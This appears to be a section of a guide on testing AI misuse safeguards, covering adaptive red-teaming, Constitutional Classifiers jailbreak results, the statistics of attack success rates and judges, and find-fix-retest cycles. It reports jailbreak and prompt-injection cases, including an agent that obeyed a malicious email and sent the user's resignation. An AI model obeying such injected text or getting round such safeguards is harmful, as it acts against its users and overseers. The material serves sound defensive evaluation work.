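Before an adaptive test begins, the team must decide what counts as a fair attempt. AISI's *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* gives developers a step-by-step plan and a template for testing protections against misuse. The email assistant's filter is simpler, but its team faces similar decisions.

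The threat model might again be the stranger with one week who cannot see the summaries. The testers should have at least as much access as this stranger, and preferably more. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025) reports that many developers give testers access equal to or greater than an adversary's, in some cases including the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), to get a cautious estimate of the risk. The email assistant's testers might see every summary and read the filter's design documents. The extra access partly makes up for having only two testers and one week, when the world's attackers have no time limit. But an attack that succeeds with this access might not work for the stranger, so the team should check whether it also succeeds without it.

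The number of queries an attack is allowed has a large effect on its measured success rate. In the tests by Nasr and colleagues, the automated attack on GPT-5 Mini with MELON succeeded in 71% of cases, but half of those successes took more than 110 queries, so a limit of 110 would have roughly halved the reported rate. Most of their searches stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries, which suggests that the limit of 800 was ample for that software, though not necessarily for a person or a better program.

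Testers set a stopping rule in advance to decide when they will give up. The email assistant's team might stop after 80 hours of work, or earlier if they have worked at least 40 hours and made no progress in the last 20. Without a rule, people tend to stop when the result suits them. Those who want to release the product will stop after a few failed attacks, and those who want to publish a successful attack will continue until one works.

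As in any mitigation check, the testers also attack the assistant with the filter off. If they fail there too, their failure is not evidence that the filter works, and the attack was probably too weak to test it. If they succeed in 60% of attempts without the filter and 45% with it, the filter has some effect, but it is much weaker than it appeared when the stored messages succeeded only 1% of the time. The testers should also send ordinary email through the same version of the filter, at the same settings, to measure over-refusal. Otherwise a developer can easily use one threshold to show that the filter blocks most attacks and another to show that it rarely blocks ordinary email.

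Nasr and colleagues would set no practical limit on the attacker's computing power, because they want to know whether a defence works at all, not how long it lasts. They do not consider a defence secure if a day of computing on a cluster of commercial processors can break it. This is a sensible standard for researchers who claim to have solved prompt injection. But a company that claims only that its defence can withstand a stranger with a week to attack it needs to know what that stranger could do, and a test with many times the stranger's computing power would measure something else.

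### One control at a time, then all of them

Most products have several protections, and the Frontier Model Forum describes testing each one alone and all of them together. A team can test a filter alone before the rest of the product exists, to find where the filter is weak. Testing the whole system shows what an attacker would face and can reveal faults that arise only when the protections are combined.

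How well defences work together is hard to predict from testing each one separately. Suppose two filters each miss 10% of a set of attacks, and an attack has to pass both. Only 1% of the attacks will get through if the filters' mistakes are unrelated, but if both miss the same attacks, 10% will, the same as with one filter. An attacker who adapts will look for messages that pass both, so their success rate could be higher than 10%.

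In an encouraging example from Gemini's calendar scenario, a warning placed after the untrusted text limited the best attack's success rate to 10.8% on Gemini 2.0. Gemini 2.5's training alone limited it only to 94.6%, but adding the warning lowered it to 6.2%. The training seems to have had little effect by itself but may have helped slightly when combined with the warning. Shi and colleagues add that the warning could interfere when a user does want to share private information with someone they trust.

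In the tests by Nasr and colleagues, adding a filter to MetaSecAlign usually did little to stop the adaptive attack. The attack succeeded 96% of the time against the model alone, 95% with PromptGuard and 94% with Protect AI. PIGuard lowered the success rate to 64%, but the system then completed only 38% of ordinary tasks, down from 73%.

### Constitutional Classifiers, version by version

Anthropic has published unusually detailed tests of its Constitutional Classifiers, a family of filters that block requests and replies about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Developers write a "constitution" that lists permitted and forbidden topics, and language models generate training examples from it. The main threat is a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on nearly all questions in a field, because a person without expertise would need answers to many questions to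 build a weapon. The published results come from several systems, though people often quote them as if they came from one.

The first system was a prototype. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) invited 405 people to attack it and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. About 183 people took an active part. The researchers told participants how the system was designed and, for most of the programme, let them revise a submission after learning which answers had passed. Participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours on the attacks, plausibly between about 3,200 and 7,400. None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten target questions that were at least half as detailed as those from a model without safeguards.

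The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Anthropic's chat service, so the company could not have released it. Human red-teamers had shown that a very strict filter can resist a serious effort to break it, but they had not shown this for a filter that lets through enough ordinary traffic to be usable.

The combined test found a fault that a test of the filter alone would have missed. The filter flagged a harmful reply, but a programming error let the system send up to 128 more tokens (roughly a hundred words) after the stop signal. The report of this fault at first looked like a universal jailbreak.

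Sharma and colleagues then built a revised version to refuse far less, with narrower rules on chemical weapons. In automated tests that included some kinds of attack absent from its training, 86% of attacks succeeded without the classifiers and under 5% succeeded with them. In a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. With the prototype's broader rules, the improved method refused about 1.74% of traffic.

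The red-teamers attacked the prototype, and nobody in that programme tried to adapt their attacks to the revised version. The paper's summary mentions the thousands of hours of red-teaming close to the 0.38 points, so a hasty reader could wrongly conclude that both apply to the same system.

In February 2025 Anthropic let the public attack a usable version in a demonstration focused on chemical weapons. It challenged participants to pass all eight levels with a single "universal" jailbreak, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic claims new AI security method blocks 95% of jailbreaks*. The Decoder reported that after six days, about 3,700 hours of collective effort and 300,000 messages, one participant had passed every level, but nobody had found a universal jailbreak. By the end, four of the 339 participants had passed every level, one of them with a universal jailbreak, according to an unofficial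 summary also titled *Constitutional Classifiers*. The static success rate of under 5% was little help in predicting whether or when this would happen.

Anthropic's researchers have since rebuilt the system. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports a separate round of human red-teaming for each of four designs. The first, called the last generation, checks requests and replies separately. The second, the exchange classifier, reads each reply together with the request. The third saves money by having a small classifier screen everything and pass suspicious cases to a larger one. The fourth, intended for production, does the first screening with a probe, a detector that reads the guarded model's internal activity and needs very little compute. The paper counts a jailbreak as "high-risk" if it obtained at least half the normal detail on more than five of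 eight questions.

| Design | Attempts by red-teamers | High-risk jailbreaks | Jailbreaks that answered all eight questions | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 0.036% |
| Production | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 0.050% |

Red-teamers in the paid programme found no universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system, but Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that outside experts did, using substantial effort and automated tools. The programme's red-teamers were a reasonable stand-in for many attackers, but not for those experts.

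The production design has the lowest rate of high-risk jailbreaks, at about 0.005 per thousand attempts, but it also had the fewest attempts. If it were as easy to break as the two-stage design, and attempts were independent, there would be nearly an even chance of finding no more than one high-risk jailbreak in 198,000 attempts. The designs also guarded different models, and the researchers changed the questions and the payments between some of the rounds. There is reasonable evidence that the newer designs are stronger than the last generation, but only weak evidence that the fourth is stronger than the second or third. The fourth does need much less computing power, about a fortieth of what the exchange classifier uses.

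Static attacks were useful in developing these designs. Cunningham and colleagues compared detectors on about 7,000 stored exchanges from earlier red-teaming. The mistakes of the probe and an external classifier were more independent than those of two external classifiers, so pairing the probe with a classifier caught more attacks. Human testers would have taken a long time to establish this. But the researchers used the same exchanges to set each detector's weight and to score the results, so the scores are probably too high. The human red-teaming is much better evidence of how the finished system performs.

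### Hours as a measure of strength

When testers eventually break every defence, their success rate is little help in comparing defences, but the time or money they needed can still show which is better. Computer Weekly, for example, reported that the time AISI's red-teamers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours.

The effort needed to break a defence is hard to measure. The single high-risk jailbreak of the production classifiers took its finder 30 hours, but the red-teamers together spent about 1,736 hours on the system. The first figure is closer to what a gifted attacker would need, and the second is closer to the hours someone would pay for if they hired a crowd and waited for one success. An average over successful attackers can be particularly misleading because it leaves out everyone who tried and failed. That average was 33 hours for the two-stage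 system and 27 hours for the last generation's four most complete jailbreaks, a small difference even though red-teamers found high-risk jailbreaks of the last generation about twice as often per attempt.

A jailbreak can also make the model less capable. In a test by Cunningham and colleagues, Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% of a set of difficult science questions correctly. Under two attacks similar to those that had beaten the previous generation of classifiers, it answered 32.3% and 49% correctly. Someone who needs a long series of correct answers would be much worse off using either attack than using an undefended model. The gap between the two attacks' scores worried the researchers because it suggests that attackers could find methods that reduce the model's ability less.

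The main objection to measuring attackers' effort is that only the first attacker has to make the full effort. If one person spends 30 hours on a jailbreak and 100 others each need half an hour to copy it, the average time per attacker is (30 + 100 × 0.5)/101, or about 0.8 hours. The 30-hour figure is then of little use to a company worried about many careless users. It is more useful if the attacker works alone, or if the company notices the shared method and blocks it quickly, as Peng and colleagues proposed with rapid response.

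Automation reduces the effort needed even by the first attacker. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. The number of hours human testers need to break a defence can therefore go out of date even if the defence doesn't change. A team that reports this number should say when it made the measurement, what tools the testers had and whether they had seen earlier jailbreaks, and should measure again when better tools appear.

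## How many tests does each claim need, and how should the numbers be read?

An attack that rarely succeeds can easily fail ten times in a row even if the fix does nothing. Suppose that before the fix, the malicious message got its link into 2% of the email assistant's summaries (this and all the other figures for the email assistant are invented). If the fix does nothing, each replay still has a 98% chance of producing no link, so the probability of ten clean replays is 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%. The team would need to run 149 replays for the probability of all of them being clean to fall below 5%.

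If the attack succeeded at a rate *p* before the fix, the number of clean replays the team needs is

*n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*)

| Success rate before the fix | Clean replays needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The team therefore has to measure the old version's success rate first. Even a single prompt can be misjudged if it is run only once. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) compared the verdict on a single reply from Llama 3.1 8B with the majority verdict on 20 replies to the same prompt. The two verdicts agreed 92.5% of the time, so a team that sent each prompt once would have misjudged about one prompt in 13.

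### What a clean run rules out

If all 149 replays are clean, the fix has probably done something, but the attack may still work occasionally. To find the highest success rate that fits the result reasonably well, we can ask what rate would make *n* clean trials only 5% likely:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The approximation works because ln 0.05 is about −3, and ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small. The upper bound is about 1% after 300 clean trials and about 26% after ten. If the true rate were above the bound, a clean run of that length would happen less than 5% of the time. This is not the same as a 95% chance that the true rate is below the bound.

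Kaur (2026) applies the formula to public safety benchmarks in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, crediting it to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. AdvBench, one of the best-known benchmarks, has 520 prompts, so a model that passes them all has an upper bound of 0.57% on its failure rate. That bound is useful if the harm is fairly common, but a model with a true failure rate of 0.1% would still pass all 520 prompts 59% of the time.

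A single success proves that a weakness exists, but it can also be evidence that the attack has a low success rate. Kaur compares rates of 1% and 0.5% over 520 trials. We would expect about five successes at the higher rate and two or three at the lower, so exactly one success is nearly seven times as likely at the lower rate. A run with no successes also favours the lower rate, and Kaur reports that in this case it carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a run with exactly one.

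The formula assumes that the trials are independent. Suppose the email assistant's team writes 12 malicious messages and has a language model produce 25 versions of each, for a total of 300. If the assistant resists one version, it will probably resist others from the same family, so the 300 results contain less information than they seem to. A standard correction divides the number of trials by

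1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

where *m* is the size of each family and *ρ* is the correlation between results within a family. If *ρ* is 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, and the 300 messages are worth about 88 unrelated ones. The upper bound then rises from 1% to a little over 3%. Kaur treats this as a first approximation and recommends a statistical model of the correlation where it matters.

Repeated replies to the same prompt cause a similar problem. Kaur cites Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reports that 4 out of 328 prompts produced a response that the judge rated more harmful than a standard refusal. The 95% confidence interval for the share of such prompts is 0.3% to 3.1%. But the testers collected five responses to each prompt, and the card omits how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful, so readers can't work out the rate per response, which is closer to what users would experience.

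Even with independent trials, the bound covers only attacks drawn the way the test drew them. If the 300 messages are a random sample from a program that writes scam emails in English, the bound applies to that program's emails on average. It does not cover emails in Polish or an adversary who searches for a message that works.

The messages in an adaptive test are not independent, so Kaur counts a whole campaign as one trial, even if it includes a hundred messages. For a second trial, the team has to start again with a different tester who knows nothing about the first attempt. After three failed campaigns, the upper bound on the chance that the next one succeeds is 63%, which is too high to be much use.

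A few campaigns can still be good evidence if the testers break unsafe systems much more often than acceptable ones. In one of Kaur's illustrations, the testers break 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of acceptable ones. If the email assistant initially seemed equally likely to be unsafe or acceptable, one failed campaign would lower the probability that it is unsafe from 50% to 10%. If the testers instead broke 85% of acceptable systems, the same failure would lower the probability only to 40%. Kaur notes that laboratories often build reference models known to be capable of the harm, but almost never report how often their testers succeed against them.

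### How repeated attempts add up

An upper bound of 1% sounds reassuring until one considers an attacker who can send 100 messages. If each has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.01)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

With 300 messages, the chance of at least one success rises to 95%. The team's 300 clean trials therefore don't rule out an assistant that a persistent spammer would usually break.

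The formula also depends on how success is spread across messages. Suppose 100 messages have an average success rate of 1%. If each one works 1% of the time, about 63 will have worked at least once after 100 tries each. If one message always works and the other 99 never do, only one will have worked, no matter how often the attacker repeats them. The team can't distinguish these cases by trying each message once, so it has to replay each message several times.

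Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, use the spread to predict what a more persistent attacker would achieve. They made repeated attempts at 159 harmful requests, using three attack methods against two models. From the results they estimated how the success rate varies between requests, and then predicted the share that would succeed at least once in a larger number of tries:

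*S*(*N*) ≈ 1 − (1 − *S*(*n*)) × (*n*/*N*)^*α*

Here *S*(*n*) is the share of requests that succeeded at least once in the *n* tries made, *N* is the larger number of tries, and *α* comes from the estimated spread. If 60% of requests succeed within 100 tries and *α* is 0.3, the formula predicts that about 80% will succeed within 1,000.

With 100 tries per request, the predictions for 1,000 tries were off by an average of 1.66 percentage points. A simpler method, which applies the repeated-attempts formula to each request's observed rate, was off by 12.04 points. It assumes that a request with no successes in 100 tries will never succeed, so it tends to underestimate risk.

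Feng and colleagues also found that the ranking of attacks can change with the number of tries. Against GPT-4.1-mini, one method was behind another at one try but ahead at 15. Their predictions assume that attackers repeat the same method, and apply only to the requests, model and judge used to collect the data. The researchers used automatic judges to determine the "true" results at 1,000 tries, so some of the late successes may be judging errors.

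### Correcting for the judge's errors

Suppose the email assistant's judge flags 5% of harmless summaries by mistake (false positives) and misses 20% of those that do contain the malicious link (false negatives). If the attack really succeeds 2% of the time, the judge will report

0.80 × 2% + 0.05 × 98% = 6.5%

Even after a perfect fix, the measured rate would be 5% because of the judge's false alarms. If the true rate were 2%, the judge would correctly flag 16 of 1,000 summaries, miss 4 and raise 49 false alarms, so about three quarters of the reported successes would be wrong.

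Testing each message repeatedly makes false positives much more likely. Suppose the team tries each message 50 times and counts it as successful if the judge flags any of the 50 summaries. If the judge's mistakes are independent, a perfect fix will appear to fail for 92% of messages. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) warns about this effect and recommends checking the flagged replies by hand wherever possible.

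The usual correction comes from a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen:

true rate = (observed rate − *FP*) / (1 − *FP* − *FN*)

where *FP* and *FN* are the judge's false positive and false negative rates. For the email assistant, (6.5% − 5%)/0.75 gives the correct 2%. According to *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025), the adjustment is exact when the error rates are known. In practice, the team has to estimate them from summaries that people have labelled. Those summaries should resemble the ones in the test but be separate from them, and the judge has to make errors at the same rates in both sets. It also has to do better than guessing, since the denominator is zero if *FP* and *FN* add up to 100%.

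The corrected rate can be very uncertain when successes are rare. If the team estimates a 5% false positive rate from 200 harmless summaries, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 8%. The corrected attack success rate would be 5.8% if the false positive rate were 2%, but at 8% the formula gives a negative number, which the team would have to report as zero. The team may be better off reading all 65 summaries the judge flagged, which would remove the false alarms and leave only the missed successes to estimate.

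If the judge reports no successes, the correction gives zero or less, and no formula can recover the ones it missed. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of AI agents that handle transactions, describes a batch in which the judge flagged nothing but human reviewers confirmed 23 failures.

### Detecting a change between two versions

It takes many more trials to measure a partial improvement than to show that a common attack has stopped working. If the attack success rate falls from *p*₁ to *p*₂, the number of trials needed on each version is roughly

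*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 7.85 comes from two conventional choices, a 5% chance of declaring a difference when there is none (the significance level) and an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real (the power). Detecting a fall from 10% to 5% takes about 430 trials on each version. Detecting a fall from 10% to 2% takes about 135, but detecting one from 1% to 0.5% takes 4,670, the figure Kaur gives.

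With 100 trials on each version, the team would miss a fall from 10% to 5% nearly three quarters of the time, so "no significant difference" would be a poor reason to reject the fix. Small tests can also miss a rise in over-refusal. If the fix raises the share of ordinary emails that lose a useful link from 1% to 2%, the team needs about 2,300 emails on each version to have a good chance of detecting the increase. A small test that finds "no significant increase" is therefore weak evidence that over-refusal hasn't risen.

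Beyer and colleagues show how sample size and judging can affect a comparison of two models, OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A paper by OpenAI researchers claimed that o1 was better both at refusing harmful requests and at answering harmless ones, and Beyer and colleagues estimated the underlying counts from one of its charts. On 250 harmless prompts, o1 avoided over-refusal on 232 and Claude on 222, a difference that chance could easily explain (*p* = 0.12). On 313 harmful prompts, an automatic judge scored o1 as safe on 274 and Claude on 247, which looks like a clear difference (*p* = 0.004). But when people checked the replies, o1 scored 92% and Claude 90%, and the difference was no longer significant (*p* = 0.38). The judge had underestimated Claude's safety more than o1's. Beyer and colleagues still accept the original paper's conclusion, because the OpenAI researchers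 also had larger internal datasets.

### When two attack success rates are comparable

More trials do not make two rates comparable if they measure different things. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that a comparison is meaningful only if it makes sense to compare the underlying quantities and the reported rates measure them accurately.

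One published comparison of two jailbreak methods reported success rates of 89% and 31%. For the 89% method, the researchers sampled 392 replies to each harmful request and judged the most promising one. For the other method, they sampled a single reply. A method with a 1% chance of success per reply has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 replies, so the two rates don't show which method is better.

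Chouldechova and colleagues tested how much repetition could achieve by itself. They sent 160 requests to Llama 2 7B without any jailbreak and collected 50 replies to each, with the model set to vary its wording widely. At least one reply counted as a success for 83% of the requests. An earlier study had reported 88% for the best of 17 jailbreak methods on this model. The studies' judges were not identical, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but much of the success credited to the jailbreak may have come from repeated attempts.

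The choice of requests can also make a success rate misleading. The same earlier study had reported success rates above 80% for jailbreaks on "political activities" and took this as evidence that OpenAI's models were breaking the company's policy. Chouldechova and colleagues examined the category's ten requests and judged that answering would clearly violate the policy for one, be borderline for seven and be clearly acceptable for two. A model that answers all ten may therefore mostly be doing what its developer wants.

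A judge can report different success rates for two systems whose true rates are the same, even if it is equally accurate on both. In an illustration by Chouldechova and colleagues, the true success rate is 50% for each system and the judge is right 80% of the time, yet it reports 46% for one and 60% for the other. This would happen if the judge caught 76% of real successes on the first system and wrongly counted 16% of failures as successes, while the figures for the second system were 90% and 30%.

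A fix can cause the same problem by changing how the system writes. Suppose it halves the email assistant's true attack success rate from 4% to 2%, but the new summaries include security warnings that confuse the judge and raise its false positive rate from 1% to 5%. The reported rate will rise from about 4.2% to 6.5%, and the fix will seem to have made things worse. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that correcting both versions' results with the same judge error rates can also get the direction of the change wrong. The team should label a sample of summaries from each version. Beyer and colleagues suggest checking about 100 replies by hand for any new attack or defence.

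Their own experiments show how far supposedly minor choices can shift results. When they ran one attack against Llama 3.1 8B with several reasonable technical settings, such as different templates for formatting the conversation, the success rate ranged from 71% to 85%. They also compared two widely used judges on more than five million replies. The gap between the attack success rates measured by the two judges varied by up to 25% between attacks and 24% between models, so changing the judge could change which model looks safer.

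Beyer and colleagues also present the case for small tests, which are cheaper and let researchers try more ideas. Small tests are reasonable when the effect is large. Fifty trials are enough to show that an attack works nearly every time, or that a fix has cut its success rate from 90% to 5%, but too few to rank two systems with attack success rates of 50% and 55%. Even with 150 trials, 75 successes give a confidence interval of about 42% to 58%.

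### Forecasting failures too rare to appear in a test

A company may test a model on thousands of messages before release and then receive millions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict the failures that appear only at the larger scale. Their method uses the probability that each test message will produce the failure, even if it has never done so. They extend the trend in the ten highest probabilities from the test to larger numbers of messages.

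Suppose the email assistant's team replays each of 1,000 malicious messages many times. The tenth most successful message works 0.1% of the time, and the most successful works 1% of the time. In other words, about one message in 100 reaches a rate of 0.1%, and one in 1,000 reaches 1%. The method assumes that −ln *p* shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of messages grows tenfold. Here it goes from 6.9 to 4.6, a fall of one third. Two more falls of one third bring it to about 3.1 and then 2.0. The method therefore predicts a success rate of about 5% for the worst message in 10,000 and about 13% for the worst in 100,000. (Jones and colleagues fit a line to all ten of the highest values instead of using only two.)

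The researchers tested this on Claude models, with up to 100,000 machine-written queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all the sample sizes they tried, 72% of forecasts were that close. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the probabilities instead of just the highest ones. Underestimates are the more dangerous error because they could lead a company to release a system it should have fixed.

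With a tenfold margin of error, a 13% forecast for the email assistant could mean a true success rate anywhere from 1.3% to 100%. A team might be able to conclude from such a forecast that it needs a stronger defence, but not that its current defence is enough.

Most of these forecasts concerned the probability that a model would produce one particular sentence, which researchers can calculate with little computation from the model's word probabilities. A harmful answer can take many forms, so measuring the chance of any of them usually requires many replies to each query. Jones and colleagues did this in a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku. In 75% of the cases where no test query reached a 50% success rate but a query in the larger set did, they had correctly predicted that one would.

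The forecast fails if the ten highest values are unrepresentative, either by chance or because the test was too small to include any of the most dangerous kinds of message. It can also fail if later messages come from a different source. For example, if scammers start hiding their instructions in attachments, a trend based on ordinary text will not predict their success. Jones and colleagues assume that attackers do not adapt, and they checked their forecasts only up to about a thousand times the size of the test. They expect the trend to continue to billions of queries but lacked the resources to verify this.

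*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) describes fine-tuning a model to make forecasts of its highest risk scores more accurate. A team that used this technique would still need to check whether the model had become safer, since a model that fails predictably can still fail often.

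## How do teams organise finding, fixing and verifying as a repeated cycle?

An attack success rate applies to one version of a system, and each model update or filter adjustment creates a new version. To know whether an old failure is still fixed, a team needs a record of what failed, what was changed in response and the results of retesting. The table shows such a record for the email assistant's malicious link.

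| Entry | Email assistant |
|---|---|
| Finding | A hidden instruction in a stranger's email put a malicious link in 4 of 200 summaries (March version, original message attached) |
| Severity | High, because any stranger can send the email and users trust the summaries |
| Cause | The model obeys instructions in the emails it reads, and the display program makes every link clickable |
| Owner | The engineer in charge of the display program, by 15 April |
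| Fix | The display program removes links unless the sender is in the user's address book (April version) |
| Independent retest | A tester who did not work on the fix saw no malicious links in 300 replays and 300 variants, while 2 of 200 ordinary emails lost a link the user needed |
| Regression test | The original message and ten variants, before every release |
| Monitoring | A weekly count of removed links and of complaints about missing ones |

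Someone who has never seen the failure should be able to reproduce it from the first entry. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) proposes a standard form with fields for the system, the time, a description of the flaw, the steps to reproduce it and the policies it violates. For flaws in a model's output, the form also includes how often relevant prompts produce the bad result. The retester needs that frequency to work out how many replays without a failure are enough to accept the fix.

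Teams deal with the most severe findings first, and this ordering matters more as flaws become easier to find. After a pilot that used AI models to look for vulnerabilities in public code, the UK government concluded that the number of issues found mattered less than whether triage (sorting findings by urgency) directed limited staff to the right ones. Filtering out low-confidence findings kept reviewers focused, but the remaining findings still had to go through the ordinary patching process, which depends on people.

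The owner should be one person, but with AI products it is often unclear who that is. The email assistant's company could change the display program, or the language model's supplier could train the model to ignore hidden instructions, and each might reasonably expect the other to act. *Mind the Gap* (2024), a position paper on reporting AI security flaws, lists vulnerability ownership among the unresolved problems.

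### What a retest can conclude

The retest uses the steps for checking a fix described earlier, and it can end in several ways.

| Outcome | What the tester saw | What happens to the record |
|---|---|---|
| Closed | No malicious links from the original message or its variants, and few ordinary emails lost a link | The message becomes a regression test, and monitoring continues |
| Partly fixed | Malicious links have gone from most summaries but still appear when someone forwards the email | The finding stays open for forwarded emails, and someone rates its severity again |
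| Not fixed | Links appear about as often as before | The owner checks whether the fix reached the product, then whether the stated cause was right |
| New failure | The links are gone, but summaries of long emails come out blank | The team opens a second record that refers to the first |
| Risk accepted | Links still get through from hijacked accounts of people the user knows | A named manager accepts the risk, with reasons and a date for reconsidering it |

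A single retest can produce two of these outcomes, for instance when a fix stops the attack but breaks something else. If the test is small, the tester may be unable to tell a partial fix from a failed one, so the record should include the counts as well as the verdict.

Accepting a risk is a management decision and doesn't stop the attack from working. If the team marks the finding "closed", the next reader will probably assume the attack no longer works. Setting a date to reconsider the decision is useful because the reasons for accepting the risk may stop applying. A company might accept the risk from hijacked accounts while its assistant can only write summaries, but find that risk unacceptable once the assistant can send money.

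### When to reopen a closed finding

Woolslayer points out in *Europe's New AI Security Standard* that AI products keep changing after launch, as companies update models and guardrails and add integrations and data flows. He works for HackerOne, which runs bug bounties and so benefits from continuous testing, but the point still matters because each of these changes can undo a fix.

A new model is the most obvious trigger for repeating the cycle. Engineers may have trained the old model to resist an attack but not the new one. The new model may also be better at following instructions, including an attacker's. When Microsoft's red-teamers tested the company's Phi-3 language models, they noticed that the larger ones generally followed instructions better. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* suggests this may also make them more susceptible to jailbreaks.

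A new tool permission can make an old weakness more harmful. If the email assistant gains the ability to send messages, a hidden instruction that once made it put a link in a summary might now make it forward the user's mail to a stranger, and the rule about links would not stop it. A new data source gives attackers another way to attack. If the assistant starts to read shared documents, the address-book rule may not work, because a document has no sender to look up.

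Filter settings are easy to overlook because changing one can take only a few seconds. The email assistant's company might relax its rule after complaints about missing links without considering this a new version. According to OpenAI, AISI tested the company's protections against biological misuse in 2025 and found product configurations in which malicious content could get in or out without triggering moderation.

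A team can use the entries for cause and fix to decide which findings to retest after a change, rather than retesting them all. The rule about links is in the display program, so a new model should leave it intact, but a redesign of the display program might remove it. A fix trained into the model should survive that redesign but might be lost with a new model.

### Who finds, who fixes and who checks

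Microsoft's red team only identifies risks. Product teams develop the mitigations, and one weakness may need several. This division makes sense because the people who built a product know best how to change it, and red-teamers who didn't design a fix have no reason to test it leniently. But a product team with a deadline will be tempted to choose the narrowest fix that stops the reported attack, so someone outside that team should decide whether to close the finding. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* doesn't specify who makes that decision at Microsoft.

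In purple teaming, the attackers (the red team) and the defenders (the blue team) work together, alternating repeatedly between attack and repair. Microsoft's red-teamers think this may make a system harder to attack than a single round of red-teaming would, because a mitigation can introduce new risks. That reason supports repeating the cycle, which two separate teams could also do by taking turns. They would also catch the new risks, but more slowly, since each team would have to work out what the other had done.

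The main danger of joint work is that the defence becomes tailored to the attackers who helped build it. People who discuss a system every week also tend to form the same ideas about where its weaknesses are. A reasonable compromise is to let both sides work together until they believe a fix is ready, then give the final retest to someone who took no part. This tester can have full access to the design and still be independent, as long as they have no stake in the fix and bring attacks the defenders have not seen.

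### Published cycles compared

Microsoft prepared its Phi-3 models in 2024 with what it called "break-fix" cycles. Red-teamers attacked the models, developers mitigated the failures, and the red-teamers attacked again, until the models withstood a wide range of attacks. Microsoft's red-teamers describe these rounds without giving success rates, so readers can't tell how much each round achieved or whether serious failures were still turning up in the last one.

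The red-teamers later tested the Phi-3.5 models in English, Chinese, Spanish and Dutch. The developers had done the later stages of training, including safety training, only in English, but refusals and resistance to jailbreaks carried over to the other languages "surprisingly well". This was a good test of whether the models had learned something general, because the training could not have been fitted to attacks in those languages. The red-teamers caution that languages with less training data need further study.

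OpenAI's account of its Atlas browser describes a more automated cycle. Atlas includes an agent that can read web pages, click and type on the user's behalf. Fortune (2025) reported in October 2025 that users had already shared successful prompt injections against it. Two months later, OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) explained how the company was trying to find such attacks before outsiders did. It had trained a language model to attack the agent. The model could try each attack on a simulation of the agent and study the agent's reasoning before settling on a final version, which gave it an advantage over outsiders, who cannot see that reasoning.

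The automated attacker found strategies that had not appeared in OpenAI's human red-teaming or in outside reports. In one demonstration, a user asked the agent to draft an out-of-office reply. The agent read a malicious email in the inbox, obeyed it and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive. OpenAI retrained the agent, prioritising attacks it failed to resist, and strengthened the safeguards around it. All Atlas users received the retrained model.

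OpenAI's post gives no attack success rate for the old agent or the new one, and no measure of over-refusal. The post is good evidence that OpenAI found a new class of attack and responded, but it does not show how much harder the attack became to carry out. OpenAI could have measured this by running a new search for attacks against each version, with the same computing power. It acknowledges that prompt injection is unlikely to be fully "solved", so even a good result would resolve only particular findings.

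The US and British institutes brought in attackers from outside the companies. CAISI, the US institute, combined two flaws in ChatGPT Agent into a working attack, and OpenAI fixed both within one business day of the report. Because the attack had worked about half the time, repeating it five times and seeing it fail each time would have been enough to show an improvement, but OpenAI doesn't mention a retest in its account.

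Some findings concern a product's design and have no quick fix. The research organisation FAR.AI also tested ChatGPT Agent. According to VentureBeat, it found only three partial vulnerabilities in 40 hours, but criticised the product for relying heavily on monitoring, which it considered a potential single point of failure. Fixing the three vulnerabilities would not have reduced that reliance.

AISI's work on OpenAI's biological safeguards began in May 2025 and continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. AISI attacked prototypes, OpenAI strengthened them, and AISI attacked again. The two teams met roughly once a week. AISI's testers could read the reasoning of the models that monitor conversations, use versions of the main model with some guardrails removed, and switch off individual protections. OpenAI also did not ban their accounts for suspicious behaviour.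 The testers produced more than a dozen detailed reports, and in response OpenAI changed the product's engineering, corrected how it enforced policies, and trained its classifiers further.

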